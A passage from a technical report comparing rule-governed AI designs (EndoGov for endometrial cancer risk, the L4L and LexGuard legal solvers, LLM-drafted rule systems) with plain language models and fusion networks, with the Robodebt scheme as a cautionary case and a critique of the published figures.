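Choosing the higher risk group in a tie applies the principle that the strictest outcome wins only to ties, whereas the Fail-Safe Union applies it to every case. This does less damage because the POLE rule can still lower a patient's risk group, but it favours overtreatment. EndoGov misclassified 22 soft-path patients and, according to the detailed breakdown, put 20 of them in a group that was too high. (The paper's text gives 16, which covers only the low-risk patients.) Dai and colleagues consider this bias consistent with their cautious approach, but some low-risk patients could receive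 treatment they don't need.

### Constraint solvers and L4L

Designers can also write rules as constraints and use a solver to derive what follows from them. An *SMT solver* is a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. If they can't, it can identify a set of conditions that conflict. For EndoGov's overlapping rules, an engineer could use an SMT solver to search for a patient who matches both rules but gets a different risk group from each. It would return a patient whose stage IB tumour has a repair defect.

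L4L, a system for Chinese criminal law from November 2025, puts a solver at the centre of each decision. As Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, describe it, the system works in four stages:

1. A language model translates statutes and judicial interpretations into constraints. The system tests these on past cases and repairs them where the results differ from the known outcomes.
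2. Two models read the new case, one instructed to seek a conviction and the other an acquittal. For each suspect, both list the facts and the statutes that might apply.
3. The solver tests which statutes cover the facts, and then which clauses of those statutes do.
4. Another model, called the judge, writes the verdict and chooses a sentence within the range that the solver found, using similar past cases as context.

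In the paper's example, a man sold MDMA for 1,000 yuan and later surrendered to the police. The solver tested the clauses of the drug-trafficking article from the most to the least severe. The first two failed because the quantity was too small, and the third was satisfiable, which limited the sentence to three years. L4L produced a sentence of about one year, which was closer to the real sentence than the two years produced by a model given only a prompt.

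The example also contains a mistake that the solver could not detect. The case summary gives the weight as 10 grams, but both models recorded 6. The next threshold is 20 grams, so the error made no difference here. If the true weight had been 22 grams and both models had recorded 18, the solver would have approved the wrong clause.

The table compares L4L with GPT-5.2, the OpenAI model it is built on, using LeCaRDv2, a collection of Chinese criminal cases. The figures come from a March 2026 revision. Specific provisions define offences, and general provisions cover circumstances such as surrender or an earlier conviction.

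| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | L4L |
|---|---|---|
| Specific provisions: share of predictions that were correct | 70.7% | 81.0% |
| Specific provisions: share of applicable ones found | 81.1% | 77.1% |
| Specific provisions: F1 score | 75.5% | 79.0% |
| General provisions: F1 score | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| Average sentencing error | 8.8 months | 8.3 months |
| Legally valid sentences | 94.2% | 94.6% |

The solver makes the system more selective. L4L proposes fewer statutes that don't apply, but it also misses more that do. The gain in sentencing accuracy is only half a month, and each case requires about ten model calls, takes 107 seconds and costs eight cents.

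When Chen and colleagues removed the solver, the F1 score for specific provisions fell to 61.0% and the sentencing error rose to 20.9 months. GPT-5.2 did much better than that with no pipeline at all, so the solver mostly makes up for problems that the rest of the pipeline introduces. The modest difference in the table is therefore a fairer measure of the system's benefit than the effect of removing the solver.

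For L4L, the last row measures how often the judge model kept to the solver's result. The model departed from that result in 5.4% of cases, because nothing checks the sentence after the model writes it. EndoGov's validator runs last, which prevents this kind of failure whenever the fields are correct.

L4L's handling of conflicts creates another risk. If the solver finds no consistent outcome, it returns the conflicting conditions to a language model, which revises the facts or the constraints and tries again. This can correct a misreading of a document, but it can also lead the model to change a correct fact because that fact prevents a verdict. The decision record should therefore keep the original facts beside the revised ones.

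### Choosing the more specific rule

The L4L paper gives two accounts of what happens when a case fits several clauses. According to the text, the solver lists all of them and a later step chooses one, but the printed algorithm picks the most severe clause and stops. The second method is hard to defend for prison sentences, because criminal courts normally resolve doubt in the defendant's favour.

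LexGuard, a successor system, adds the long-standing legal principle that a specific provision takes precedence over a general one. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines specificity in a way that a solver can test. Clause A is more specific than clause B if every case that satisfies A also satisfies B, but not the reverse.

This definition would settle EndoGov's p53 tie without priority numbers or special links. Every patient who matches the exception has abnormal p53 and so also matches the p53 rule, but many patients match only the p53 rule, so the exception is more specific and wins. The definition can't rank the POLE rule against the tumour-type rule, because each covers patients whom the other doesn't. A person has to choose between those two based on medical evidence and record the choice as a priority.

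LexGuard was also better at distinguishing similar offences, such as theft and fraud. When at least one statute in a group of similar ones applied, it selected exactly the right ones in 88.7% of cases, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.2 alone.

LexGuard's rules for prison sentences show how sensible constraints can conflict when combined. Aggravating factors raise the minimum sentence and mitigating factors lower the maximum. Suppose a clause allows 0 to 36 months, an aggravating factor raises the minimum by 20 months, and a mitigating factor lowers the maximum by 20. The sentence must then be at least 20 months and at most 16. LexGuard therefore rejects that reading of the statute, even though it is ordinary for a defendant to have one factor of each kind.

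### Facts that are missing

A rule engine and a solver can make opposite errors when a field is empty. EndoGov's formula for molecular groups treats a missing p53 result as normal. If a patient has a grade 1 endometrioid tumour at stage IA that has grown slightly into the muscle wall, and her POLE and repair tests are normal, a missing p53 result puts her in the NSMP group, where she is classified as low-risk. If her p53 is abnormal, she should be classified as high-risk.

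The direction of the error depends on how the rule is worded. The p53 exception applies only if the tumour has not grown into the muscle wall. If the program applies the exception whenever the field contains no report of growth, an empty field lowers the patient's risk group. If the program requires an explicit entry of "no growth", an empty field leaves her in the high-risk group.

A solver can give a missing value any value that makes the conditions true. If the weight of a drug is unknown, the solver can set it to 200 grams, which makes the most severe clause satisfiable. L4L avoids this by giving every field a default value, but a default is also an assumption. The default age is 18 or over, so the system would treat a 15-year-old as an adult if the file didn't mention his age.

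A safer method is to ask the solver two questions about each clause C, given the known facts F:

- Can F and C both be true? If not, the clause doesn't apply.
- Can F and "not C" both be true? If not, the clause must apply.

If the answer to both questions is yes, the facts leave the matter open. Handschuh and colleagues build a similar distinction into their rule language. A missing fact counts as "false" only if the programmer has declared the list of such facts complete. Otherwise it remains "unknown".

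A rule engine can sometimes decide while a fact is still unknown. If a tumour is at stage III and the POLE and repair tests are normal, EndoGov's rules give "high" whether p53 is normal or abnormal, so the engine doesn't need the p53 result. For the patient with the stage IA tumour, the two possible p53 results lead to different groups, so the system should request the test.

Treating missing facts strictly leaves more cases open, especially in law, where documents omit what lawyers take for granted. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compared five language models that judged directly, reasoned through a formal version of the text, or translated the text for a solver. The models were most accurate when they did the formal reasoning themselves, but they sometimes misread the formal version or added assumptions that weren't in the text. The solver was more cautious. *Know Your Limits* also relabelled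 part of a collection of contract questions and found that a substantial share of the legally sound conclusions didn't strictly follow from the text without such assumptions. An organisation that wants a solver to reach those conclusions has to write the assumptions down as rules, which people can then dispute.

### Rules that choose the next question

If a missing fact could change the decision, the system can ask for it. Handschuh and colleagues describe a design in which rules select the next question, one model phrases it, and a second model judges whether the user has answered. The rules then determine whether to continue, ask again or hand the conversation to a person.

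In their example, an applicant must say which of two master's programmes she wants. She replies "the Master", and the second model returns "not answered" with a reason. The rules allow two attempts, so the first model rephrases the question. If she fails to answer again, an admissions officer takes over, and an unanswered question never counts as a "no".

In Handschuh and colleagues' simulated intake interviews, a rule-controlled hybrid decided all 770 runs correctly, with 4 to 96 questions per interview. A model that had to apply the same rules during the conversation was right in 39 of 60 runs with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. In these longer interviews, 45 of its 50 errors were unsafe. Costs were about the same at both lengths. The hybrid also worked with smaller models, because each call involved only one question.

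The design was at first less accurate than a model alone in a test of telephone triage, where the task was to determine how urgently simulated callers needed help. The rule-controlled system was right in 243 of 280 runs, and the model alone in 274. The stored verdicts and reasons showed that all of the rule-controlled system's errors came from one fault in how the second model judged answers. After the researchers corrected the fault in one place, the system was right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers. That made it about as accurate as the model alone, at a lower cost per call.

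This kind of control suits a process whose questions designers can list in advance, such as an interview or an eligibility check. It is less useful when the relevant facts are hard to foresee, because the rules can only select questions about fields that already exist. If a patient mentions a symptom that no field covers, the conversation will continue with the next question unless the design includes a way to pass such remarks to a person.

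## Writing, checking and updating the rules

A rule engine applies a wrong rule just as reliably as a right one. Somebody has to write rules that match the source text and repeat that work whenever the text changes.

A short table row from the 2021 edition of the European endometrial cancer guideline, which Concin (2020) and co-authors first published online, makes a good exercise. It assigns low risk to "Stage I–II POLEmut endometrial carcinoma, no residual disease". Residual disease is cancer that the surgeons could not remove. An engineer could turn the row into a rule in six steps:

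1. Split it into conditions, outcome and exceptions. The conditions are a POLE mutation, stage I or II, and no residual disease, and the outcome is "low". A footnote adds that there are too few data to place stages III to IVA in any group, so those patients need a second rule that refers them to specialists.
2. Define an evidence field for each condition. The guideline counts a tumour as POLE-mutated only if it has a harmful variant in one part of the gene, the exonuclease domain. In the 2025 edition, Concin and colleagues put the number of such variants at 11.
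3. Link the rule to the row, the footnote and the edition.
4. Test it on cases with known answers, including cases on both sides of each limit, such as stages II and III.
5. Have a person with responsibility for how the hospital uses the guideline approve it.
6. Give the version a start date, and an end date once another version replaces it.

The first two steps are harder than they look. The content of this one rule is spread over a table row, two footnotes (the second covers tumours that also have abnormal p53) and a passage on the previous page. An engineer who remembers only that "POLE means low risk" will leave out conditions. *Beyond Molecular Classification*, a review from October 2026, warns that only a defined set of POLE mutations counts towards the low-risk assignment. If a laboratory system enters "mutated" for any POLE variant, the rule will withhold treatment from some patients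 who need it.

### Letting a model draft the rules

In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues encoded the British Nationality Act 1981 by hand as a logic program. Simpson and colleagues, who tested language models on chains of exceptions, say their company, Aethis, now uses a language model to draft rules from the same Act.

The system collects the Act, the government's policy guidance and the notes to the application form, and gives each passage a tag. The model writes rules in a small restricted language and cites a tag for each. Ordinary code then looks up the tag and stores the document, the section and a direct quotation with the rule. If the model cites no tag or one that doesn't exist, the system links the rule to the passage closest in meaning. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this fallback can pick a closely related but wrong clause.

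A compiler translates the finished rules into constraints for an SMT solver, and the system runs them on test cases written by subject experts. Each case pairs an applicant's facts with an expected answer of "eligible", "ineligible" or "undetermined". When a case fails, the system reports which constraint caused the failure, and this report informs the next draft. Later versions must also pass the old cases. The system stores each revised set of rules separately, with a reference to the set it replaces, and never alters a stored set.

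The solver applies these rules to an applicant's facts without using a model, so a silent update to a commercial model can't change how the rules work. But an update can change the next draft of the rules. Simpson and colleagues list as an open problem the possibility that an updated model will write wrong rules that pass the experts' tests by coincidence.

They also distinguish three sources of error: the system may miss part of the source text, the model may mistranslate it, or the engine may misapply the result. They claim a guarantee only for the third. The evidence on mistranslation is limited. A language model scores the quality of the drafts, and they don't disclose the thresholds. An immigration solicitor on the team wrote the nationality test scenarios and validated their formal versions, but no independent expert has reviewed the generated rules against the law. The engine scored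 perfectly on the exception chains, but that test used reference rules and so did not measure drafting. In the company's current pilot, the system prepares evaluations and solicitors make the decisions.

### How well models draft short rules

Handschuh and colleagues measured drafting with FrameX, the rule engine they used to develop their catalogue of patterns. In their example, the model receives the policy sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt" and a list of permitted terms, and drafts a rule. A checker runs the draft on cases the model can't see and returns one line of feedback. The model gets at most three attempts, and the process stops early if the same message comes back twice. A person then decides whether to adopt the rule.

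In all five live runs with one policy sentence, the model produced a rule that passed all six hidden cases. Three runs succeeded on the first attempt, and the other two each needed one repair for the same syntax error.

The wording of the error message strongly affected how often the model fixed the rule. Starting from the same faulty drafts, the model fixed the rule at the first request in 5 of 10 runs when the message was "expected ';'" and in all 10 when the message named the fix. In a larger test with 36 drafts for 12 policies, messages that named the fix raised the number of successful repairs within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15. Syntax errors therefore seem minor and easy to fix. But a single sentence about receipts is far easier to translate than a statute, and these tests don't show how well a model would translate nested exceptions.

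For larger rule sets, Handschuh and colleagues compared model reviewers with static checks, which are programs that examine rules without running any cases. A static check can find a rule that will never apply, such as one for claims above 1,000 francs that follows a rule settling every claim above 500. The static checks found every structural fault the researchers had planted, at every size and without calling a model. With 64 rules, model reviewers found an unreachable rule in only 2 or 3 of 10 cases. Ordinary code is clearly better suited to structural checking, but it cannot detect that a limit was set at the wrong amount, such as 500 francs instead of 50.

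### What passing tests cannot show

Suppose the model had drafted "500 francs or more" instead of "above 500 francs", and the six hidden cases were claims of 50, 200, 450, 550, 900 and 3,000 francs. The wrong rule would pass all six, because only a claim of exactly 500 francs would expose the error. Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that their process can't detect an error that none of the cases covers.

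Simpson and colleagues' test of the "life in the UK" requirement covers the age limits well, because it would reveal an error of one year at either limit. An applicant meets the requirement by passing a test, being under 18 or at least 65, having a medical exemption, or benefiting from an official's discretion. The researchers combined three yes-or-no fields with seven ages (15, 17, 18, 30, 64, 65 and 70) to produce 56 scenarios (2 × 2 × 2 × 7).

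The test has two other weaknesses. Only three of the 56 scenarios, in which the applicant is 18, 30 or 64 and no other route applies, have the answer "no". A broken rule that accepted everybody would still be right in the other 53, or 95%. The expected answers also come from a formula with the same five routes as the rules. If its writers had overlooked a sixth route in the Act, the rules and the expected answers would share the mistake, and all 56 scenarios would pass. Finding that kind of error requires a person to reread the Act without relying on the formula.

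Test cases also become less useful once the people writing the rules have seen them. For three of the LegalBench tasks, including hearsay, Simpson and colleagues report that they refined their drafting hints on the full set of test cases before setting half of it aside. For the other six tasks, they kept the held-out half unseen until the hints were final.

### Three EndoGov rules beside the guideline

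Dai and colleagues wrote EndoGov's twelve rules by hand. One researcher translated the guideline's table entries into triggers, outcomes and priorities, a second checked each rule against the guideline, and they returned to the original text wherever they disagreed. They also planned to have three gynaecological oncologists rate every rule independently, but had not done so when they published the paper.

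The table compares three of the printed rules with the 2021 risk table.

| Condition | EndoGov's rule | 2021 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| POLE mutation, any stage | Low | Stages I–II: low. Stages III–IVA: no group, too few data. Stage IVB: advanced metastatic |
| Abnormal p53, stage IA, no growth into the muscle wall | High-intermediate | Intermediate |
| Repair defect, endometrioid type, stage II or above | High-intermediate | Stage II: high-intermediate. Stages III–IVA: high. Stage IVB: advanced metastatic |

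The guideline entries for stages I to IVA are for patients with no residual disease. Patients at stages III to IVA with residual disease belong to the advanced metastatic group.

None of the three rules fully matches this table. EndoGov's rules also draw on a 2022 guideline from the European Society for Medical Oncology, so a difference from the table doesn't by itself prove a mistake. But Dai and colleagues name the clause in the European Society of Gynaecological Oncology's guideline as the source of the p53 exception, and that clause gives "intermediate".

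The treatment recommendations in the 2025 edition show what the differences could mean for patients:

- *POLE mutation at stage III.* EndoGov's label implies no further treatment, whereas the specialists who should discuss her case could settle on anything up to the full treatment for high risk. EndoGov's printed priorities would even label a patient at stage IVB "low", because the POLE rule outranks the rule for that stage.
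- *Abnormal p53 without growth into the muscle wall.* EndoGov's group is one step too high. For intermediate risk, doctors should consider radiotherapy from inside the vagina, and no treatment is also an option. For high-intermediate risk, the main recommendation is external radiotherapy. The patient could therefore receive heavier treatment than she needs. The 2025 edition now classes her risk as "uncertain" and generally advises against further treatment.
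- *Repair defect at stage III.* EndoGov's group is too low. The recommendations for high-intermediate risk don't include chemotherapy, whereas those for high risk do. For this tumour type at stage III, doctors should also consider a drug that helps the immune system attack the cancer. The patient could miss both.

The third error may exist only in the published table, because the running program seems to send these patients to the advanced-stage rule, which gives "high". A hospital that rebuilt the system from that table would introduce the error.

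The error in the POLE rule may have come from a small misreading of the 2021 guideline. *New Pathological and Clinical Insights in Endometrial Cancer* points out that the guideline disregards a POLE-mutated tumour's grade, cell type and spread into vessels only up to stage II. A reader could easily remember those three factors and forget the stage limit.

A further mismatch shows why accuracy figures can't replace this kind of comparison. EndoGov's printed rule for early tumours with a repair defect gives "intermediate" for all of stage IA. The guideline gives "low" if the tumour is endometrioid and low-grade, with no more than a single focus of tumour cells in vessels. Yet Dai and colleagues report that EndoGov was right for all 119 soft-path patients with a repair defect. At least one of them probably had a tumour that the guideline rates "low". If so, either the program departs from the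 printed rule or the reference labels contain the same misreading. If the labels are wrong, testing more patients with labels from the same source would not reveal the error.

Expert reviewers can also miss a rule that misstates its source. Three oncologists reviewed a sample of 20 cases from EndoGov's output and gave its overrides for POLE and p53 full marks for trustworthiness, noting that each one cited its rule and source clause. A citation makes the clause easy to look up, but it doesn't show that the rule states the clause correctly.

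### A wrong rule at scale: Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler program than EndoGov, and its central rule was wrong. The Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits from 2010–11 onwards, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian financial regulator APRA. The scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*, which spreads a person's income evenly over a longer period, although benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

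Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She earned A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, using invented rates, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. By averaging, the program would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and been overpaid A$500 each time. It would calculate a debt of 13 × A$500 = A$6,500, although she had earned nothing in those fortnights and owed nothing.

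The arithmetic is correct, and the program would treat everyone in her position the same way. Its violation rate, measured against its own rule, would be zero. Test cases with steady incomes would all pass, because the average then equals the real income, but a test case with a job loss would have exposed the problem.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Holmes calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. The government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), or an average of about A$2,000 each.

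The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government continued it for almost three more years. The New Daily reports that the inquiry also heard evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019, and in 2020 the government reduced every debt based on averaging to zero.

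Such an organisation would have needed more than extra testing. The person who approves a rule also needs the authority to withdraw it, and complaints have to reach that person. If hundreds of people dispute decisions that depend on the same rule, someone should check the rule before processing more complaints one at a time.

### Vague terms and discretion

Source texts often use words such as "substantial" or "reasonable", which a program can't apply until someone has turned them into a field. Sometimes the text defines the word, and the rule writer only has to keep the definition. Concin's 2021 guideline distinguishes a single focus of tumour cells in vessels from "substantial" invasion, which means several foci, diffuse spread or tumour cells in at least five vessels. EndoGov's rules record vessel invasion only as yes or no. If a low-grade endometrioid tumour at stage IA has a repair defect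 and a single focus, the guideline classifies it as "low", but a "yes" in EndoGov triggers a rule that classifies it as "high-intermediate". A field with the values "none", "focal" and "substantial" would prevent this.

When the text doesn't define a term, an engineer may be tempted to invent a definition. Suppose a law requires an applicant to reply within a reasonable time, and the program sets the limit at 30 days. This treats applicants consistently and gives them a clear deadline. But an applicant who replies on day 31 after a hospital stay now fails, although the law's wording might have protected her. The number is a policy decision, so the rule should label it as an interpretation and name the person who approved it. Cases just beyond the limit could go to a caseworker.

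Discretion is harder to encode because the law deliberately leaves the decision to an official. Simpson and colleagues represent it in the "life in the UK" rules with a true-or-false field called "discretion_applied". If it is true, the applicant meets the requirement. The rule is accurate, but it doesn't help decide whether an official should waive the test for a particular applicant. That may be the only difficult question in the case, and the 56 scenarios supply the answer as an input. This is one reason a perfect score on them is weak evidence of how the rules would perform on difficult applications.

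The value "false" can also mean either that an official considered a waiver and refused it or that nobody considered one. If a system enters "false" by default, an applicant who fails the other routes gets a refusal that looks like a routine application of the Act, and she may never learn that a waiver was possible. The field needs a third value, "not considered", which sends the case to an official, whose reasons should go in the decision record. This adds work only when an applicant fails every other route.

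### The cost of an update

Dai and colleagues estimate that a full update of EndoGov after a guideline change would take three to five person-days. This includes comparing the editions, rewriting the rules, rebuilding the library of guideline passages, rerunning the tests and getting clinical approval. The neural networks wouldn't need retraining. They also estimate that a team familiar with the system would need two to four weeks to adapt it to another disease. They did not measure these times, and they leave testing across guideline versions to future work.

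The estimate seems plausible for a change to an outcome or a limit, but the 2025 guideline changed more than that. It came out eight months before the EndoGov paper, whose rules still follow the older editions. The new guideline divides tumours with no specific molecular profile by whether they have receptors for the hormone oestrogen, and EndoGov has no field for this. For example, a low-grade endometrioid tumour of this kind may lack the receptors, have grown through less than half of the muscle wall, and have no tumour cells in vessels. The 2021 edition classes the patient as low risk, with no further treatment under the current recommendations, whereas the 2025 edition classes her as high risk and recommends radiotherapy and chemotherapy. To apply the new rule, a hospital needs the receptor test, a component that reads the result, and a procedure for patients who never had the test.

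An update can also change what an existing field means. The 2025 edition uses a new staging system in which some high-grade tumours confined to the body of the womb move from stage I to stage II. If a hospital entered the new stages without changing EndoGov's rules, a patient with such a tumour and a repair defect could match the rule for "stage II or above" and be classified as high-intermediate risk. Under the new guideline, she is at intermediate risk if the tumour has grown into the muscle wall but has not reached the cervix or spread substantially into vessels. Comparing the old and new rule files would not reveal the problem, because the rule's wording would be unchanged. Storing the staging edition next to the stage would let the program detect the mismatch.

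The test cases also need updating. The receptor-negative patient's expected answer was "low" under the old edition and is "high" under the new one, so a correct update will fail the old test. If engineers label each expected answer with its edition, they can tell such a failure from a real error.

The version history should also record why a rule changed. Decisions made under an old edition can remain correct after a new one replaces it, but if a rule was misread, the decisions based on it were wrong from the start. For example, if Dai and colleagues corrected the outcome of the p53 exception to "intermediate", a hospital using EndoGov would have to find every patient who had received "high-intermediate" under that rule and check whether her treatment should change.

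## Tests that compare the designs

Rules take work to write and keep current, so an organisation considering a rule-governed structure needs to know what it would gain over a simpler design. A fair test gives every design the same cases, evidence and rules. The EndoGov study comes closest to this, because Dai and colleagues tested at least one version of each design on the same 541 patients with endometrial cancer.

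### EndoGov and its simpler rivals

The last column of the table gives the conditional violation rate (C-LVR), the share of patients with a detected trigger whose final label contradicts the rule.

| System | Design | Correct risk group | C-LVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porpoise | End-to-end fusion model | 88.6% | 7.1% |
| MCAT | End-to-end fusion model | 89.3% | 7.8% |
| TransMME | End-to-end fusion model | 90.4% | 6.4% |
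| GPT-4o alone | End-to-end language model | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o with rules | Post-hoc rule wrapper | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| Rules with logistic regression | Rule-governed structure | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| EndoGov | Rule-governed structure | 94.3% | 0.93% |

Dai and colleagues retrained the fusion models on the same precomputed features that EndoGov uses, though they simplified Porpoise and MCAT. Models given only slides or only molecular data did worse, at 78% to 85%. EndoGov classified 510 patients correctly and TransMME 489, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

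The two GPT-4o rows are the paper's only test of a wrapper. The rules removed every violation but left almost half the patients in the wrong group, and Dai and colleagues conclude that a wrapper is no substitute for their design. But the poor result came from the model inside the wrapper. Without the wrapper, GPT-4o contradicted a rule for about 39 patients. Correcting those labels would raise its accuracy from 46.0% to 53.2%, very close to what the wrapper achieved. If every label that complied with a rule was right, GPT-4o correctly classified only about 64 of the 317 patients no rule covered, or 20%, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four groups.

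The wrapper also seems to have enforced only the POLE and p53 rules. EndoGov made 31 errors, 22 of them on the soft path, so it was right for 270 of its 279 hard-path patients. If the wrapper had given those 279 patients the same labels, GPT-4o would have been right for only 16 of the other 262.

### The missing wrapper

Dai and colleagues did not put a wrapper around TransMME, their strongest fusion model, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how it would have done. TransMME's violation rate of 6.4% among the 224 patients with a detected trigger means about 14 violations. If each was an error, and the wrapper detected the same triggers as EndoGov, correcting them would raise the number of patients with a correct result from 489 to 503, or 93.0%.

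That would leave it seven patients behind EndoGov and within the 95% confidence interval for EndoGov's accuracy (92.2% to 96.3%). The same calculation came within two patients of the actual result for the GPT-4o wrapper, which is some reason to trust the estimate here.

The accuracy of TransMME wrapped in all of EndoGov's mandatory rules is harder to predict. The wrapped model could differ from EndoGov only on the 262 soft-path patients, where EndoGov made 22 errors. TransMME made 52 errors in total, about 14 of them violations. If the remaining 38 were all among those 262 patients, the wrapped model would reach 91.3% accuracy. If fewer than 22 were, it would be more accurate than EndoGov. The published tables don't include the count of TransMME's soft-path errors needed to determine which is more accurate.

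### Giving the networks the molecular group

The fusion models also had less information than EndoGov because none received the molecular group as a field. As a control, Dai and colleagues gave the networks four extra inputs that specify the group directly.

TransMME's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 46.1%, and MCAT's from 89.3% to 67.9%. Versions of MCAT and Porpoise with a gate, which learns how much weight to give each input, reached about 71%. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that networks use rule-like facts less reliably than explicit rules do.

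Faulty training is a more likely explanation. A network can learn to ignore an input, so four extra numbers closely tied to the right answer shouldn't halve its accuracy. The researchers kept the old training settings, which may not have suited the new inputs. The gated versions broke fewer rules than the originals. MCAT's violation rate fell from 7.8% to 3.3% and Porpoise's from 7.1% to 1.4%, so some of the original violations probably happened because the networks lacked the decisive fact in a usable form. The control doesn't show how well a properly trained network would do with that fact.

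### What decides the open cases

In a further test, Dai and colleagues kept the rules and changed only what handles the soft path. The last column below is an estimate that assumes each version got the same 270 hard-path patients right.

| Soft path handled by | All 541 patients | 262 soft-path patients |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline table alone | 80.0% | about 62% |
| Logistic regression | 88.4% | about 79% |
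| Table and Qwen2.5-72B | 79.1% | about 60% |
| Table and Llama-3.3-70B | 88.2% | about 79% |
| Table and GPT-4o | 94.3% | 92% |

The choice of language model did not affect rule compliance. All three versions had a C-LVR of 0.93% because the same code decides the hard path in each. Accuracy, however, depended heavily on the model. With Qwen, the system did slightly worse than with no language model, and with Llama it only matched a logistic regression, which takes far less compute to run. The regression version also avoided the two violations caused by the faulty p53 exception.

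EndoGov's lead over the simpler rule-governed systems therefore depends on GPT-4o as well as the architecture. That is odd, given how badly GPT-4o did without the architecture. Presumably GPT-4o does much better when it gets the matched rules and guideline passages and judges only the cases that the table leaves in doubt. When the researchers removed the passages and kept the rules, accuracy dropped to 64.1%. The table alone reached 80.0%, so the model must have replaced many correct answers with wrong ones, unless the researchers removed more than the passages.

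### Figures that disagree

Several of EndoGov's published figures don't fit together:

- *The violation rate.* Two violations among 224 patients is 0.89%, but the paper gives 0.93%. That figure fits 2 of 215, and 215 is the number of patients whom the POLE and p53 rules settled. The rates for the gated networks also fit 215. TransMME's 6.4% fits neither total exactly, so the count of 14 violations is approximate.
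- *Errors on the hard path.* The totals imply nine errors there, but Dai and colleagues describe only two violations. A falsely detected trigger can lead to an error that complies with the rules, yet they report that nearly all false triggers still led to the right group.
- *Overall accuracy.* The researchers varied two settings of the guideline search to see whether the results were stable. Accuracy stayed between 96.2% and 96.6%, and the range of settings included the default. The headline figure for the default is 94.3%, about ten patients fewer.

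They also report 96.2% for a subset of 530 patients, which is 510 of 530. If that figure comes from the main run, the results for all 11 patients left out must have been wrong.

Discrepancies of one or two percentage points matter a great deal for the comparison with a wrapped TransMME, where the estimated gap is 1.3 points, but they don't matter when the gap between systems is 40 points.

### Patients from another collection

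Dai and colleagues also tested EndoGov on 95 patients from CPTAC, a separate American tumour collection, without adjusting it to the new data. It was right for 80 of them, or 84.2%. Rules with a logistic regression reached 68.4%, and the neural networks scored between 21% and 31%.

The networks' scores are weak evidence about the designs. Of the 95 patients, 51 were low-risk, so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 54%. Networks that score much lower have failed to adapt to the new data, as often happens when slides and laboratory methods differ. Dai and colleagues accept that modest retraining would probably help and describe the comparison as a stress test.

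EndoGov classified all 17 hard-path patients correctly and 63 of the 78 on the soft path. In 14 of the 15 errors, it put a high-risk patient in a lower group, so it recognised only 13 of the 27 high-risk patients. All 15 misclassified patients had abnormal p53 that the system had recorded as "no specific molecular profile". The p53 rule worked whenever the system detected the abnormality, but EndoGov put only five of the 20 patients with abnormal p53 in the right group. The rule's end-to-end violation rate (E2E-LVR) was therefore 75%, compared with 2.4% for POLE and p53 together in the main trigger audit.

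These errors occurred even though the reference labels came from the same guideline tables as EndoGov's rules, which favoured EndoGov. The main test may have a similar bias. Dai and colleagues report that almost all patients with a POLE mutation share one label "after guideline mapping", and that the same is true of patients with abnormal p53. This suggests that the guideline supplied those labels too.

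Survival data can be used to check the risk groups without relying on the labels. Of 537 patients from the main test with follow-up data, 90 died. The risk of death about doubled with each step up in EndoGov's risk groups, and was about seven times as high for high-risk patients as for low-risk patients (plausible range three to 18 times). The groups clearly carry medical information, but the researchers didn't do the same analysis for TransMME, so these results can't show which design sorts patients better.

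### The same facts for a model and for rules

In the EndoGov study, the guideline table scored 80.0% and GPT-4o alone scored 46.0% using the same specialist reports, but it is unclear from the paper whether GPT-4o also received the guideline. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a clearer test for lung cancer in October, reported in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*. The task was to decide which of nine treatment scenarios applies to a patient, and the model's prompt could include the guideline's own rules. Both designs received the same fields and the correct cancer stage.

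| Method | Right scenario |
|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3% |
| Model that also has the guideline's entry rules | 59.5% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% |
| The same, with nine worked examples as well | 35.4% |
| Rule engine | 79.9% |

Nearly all of the gap came from patients whose cancer had spread to other organs. For these patients, the rules were right in 86.8% of cases and the best version of the model in 52.1%. For the others, the model came within about four percentage points of the rules. When Lu and colleagues scored only whether the answer fell in the right broader group of scenarios, the model with step-by-step reasoning matched the rules at 94.2%. It usually picked the right group but often chose the wrong branch within it.

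The rules did badly when their inputs got worse. In a related test, the engine matched 67.0% of scenarios when it received typed fields and a stage that code had calculated. The same engine matched 24.7% when it received a free-text summary and a stage the model had guessed. That drop is twice the gap between the rules and the best model in the first test, so careful extraction may matter more than what applies the rules.

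The advantage also shrank at the later step of producing treatment plans. When Lu and colleagues let the model choose the scenario in their full system, agreement with the reference plans fell by only 4.7 points. On a second collection of guideline cases, the full system reached the right conclusion in 96.3% of cases, against 83.7% for the best method that left the decision to a model. On a third collection, the two were practically equal because the rules often left several treatments open and a model still had to choose.

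The models compared with the rules were all small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers used two much stronger models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only to help write the rules. Testing either of them on the nine scenarios would have been more useful to anyone choosing a design now. The reference answers are also imperfect, because a keyword program extracted them from doctors' treatment plans. Some of the engine's "errors" may be cases in which the doctor departed from the guideline.

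### A chain of yes-or-no questions

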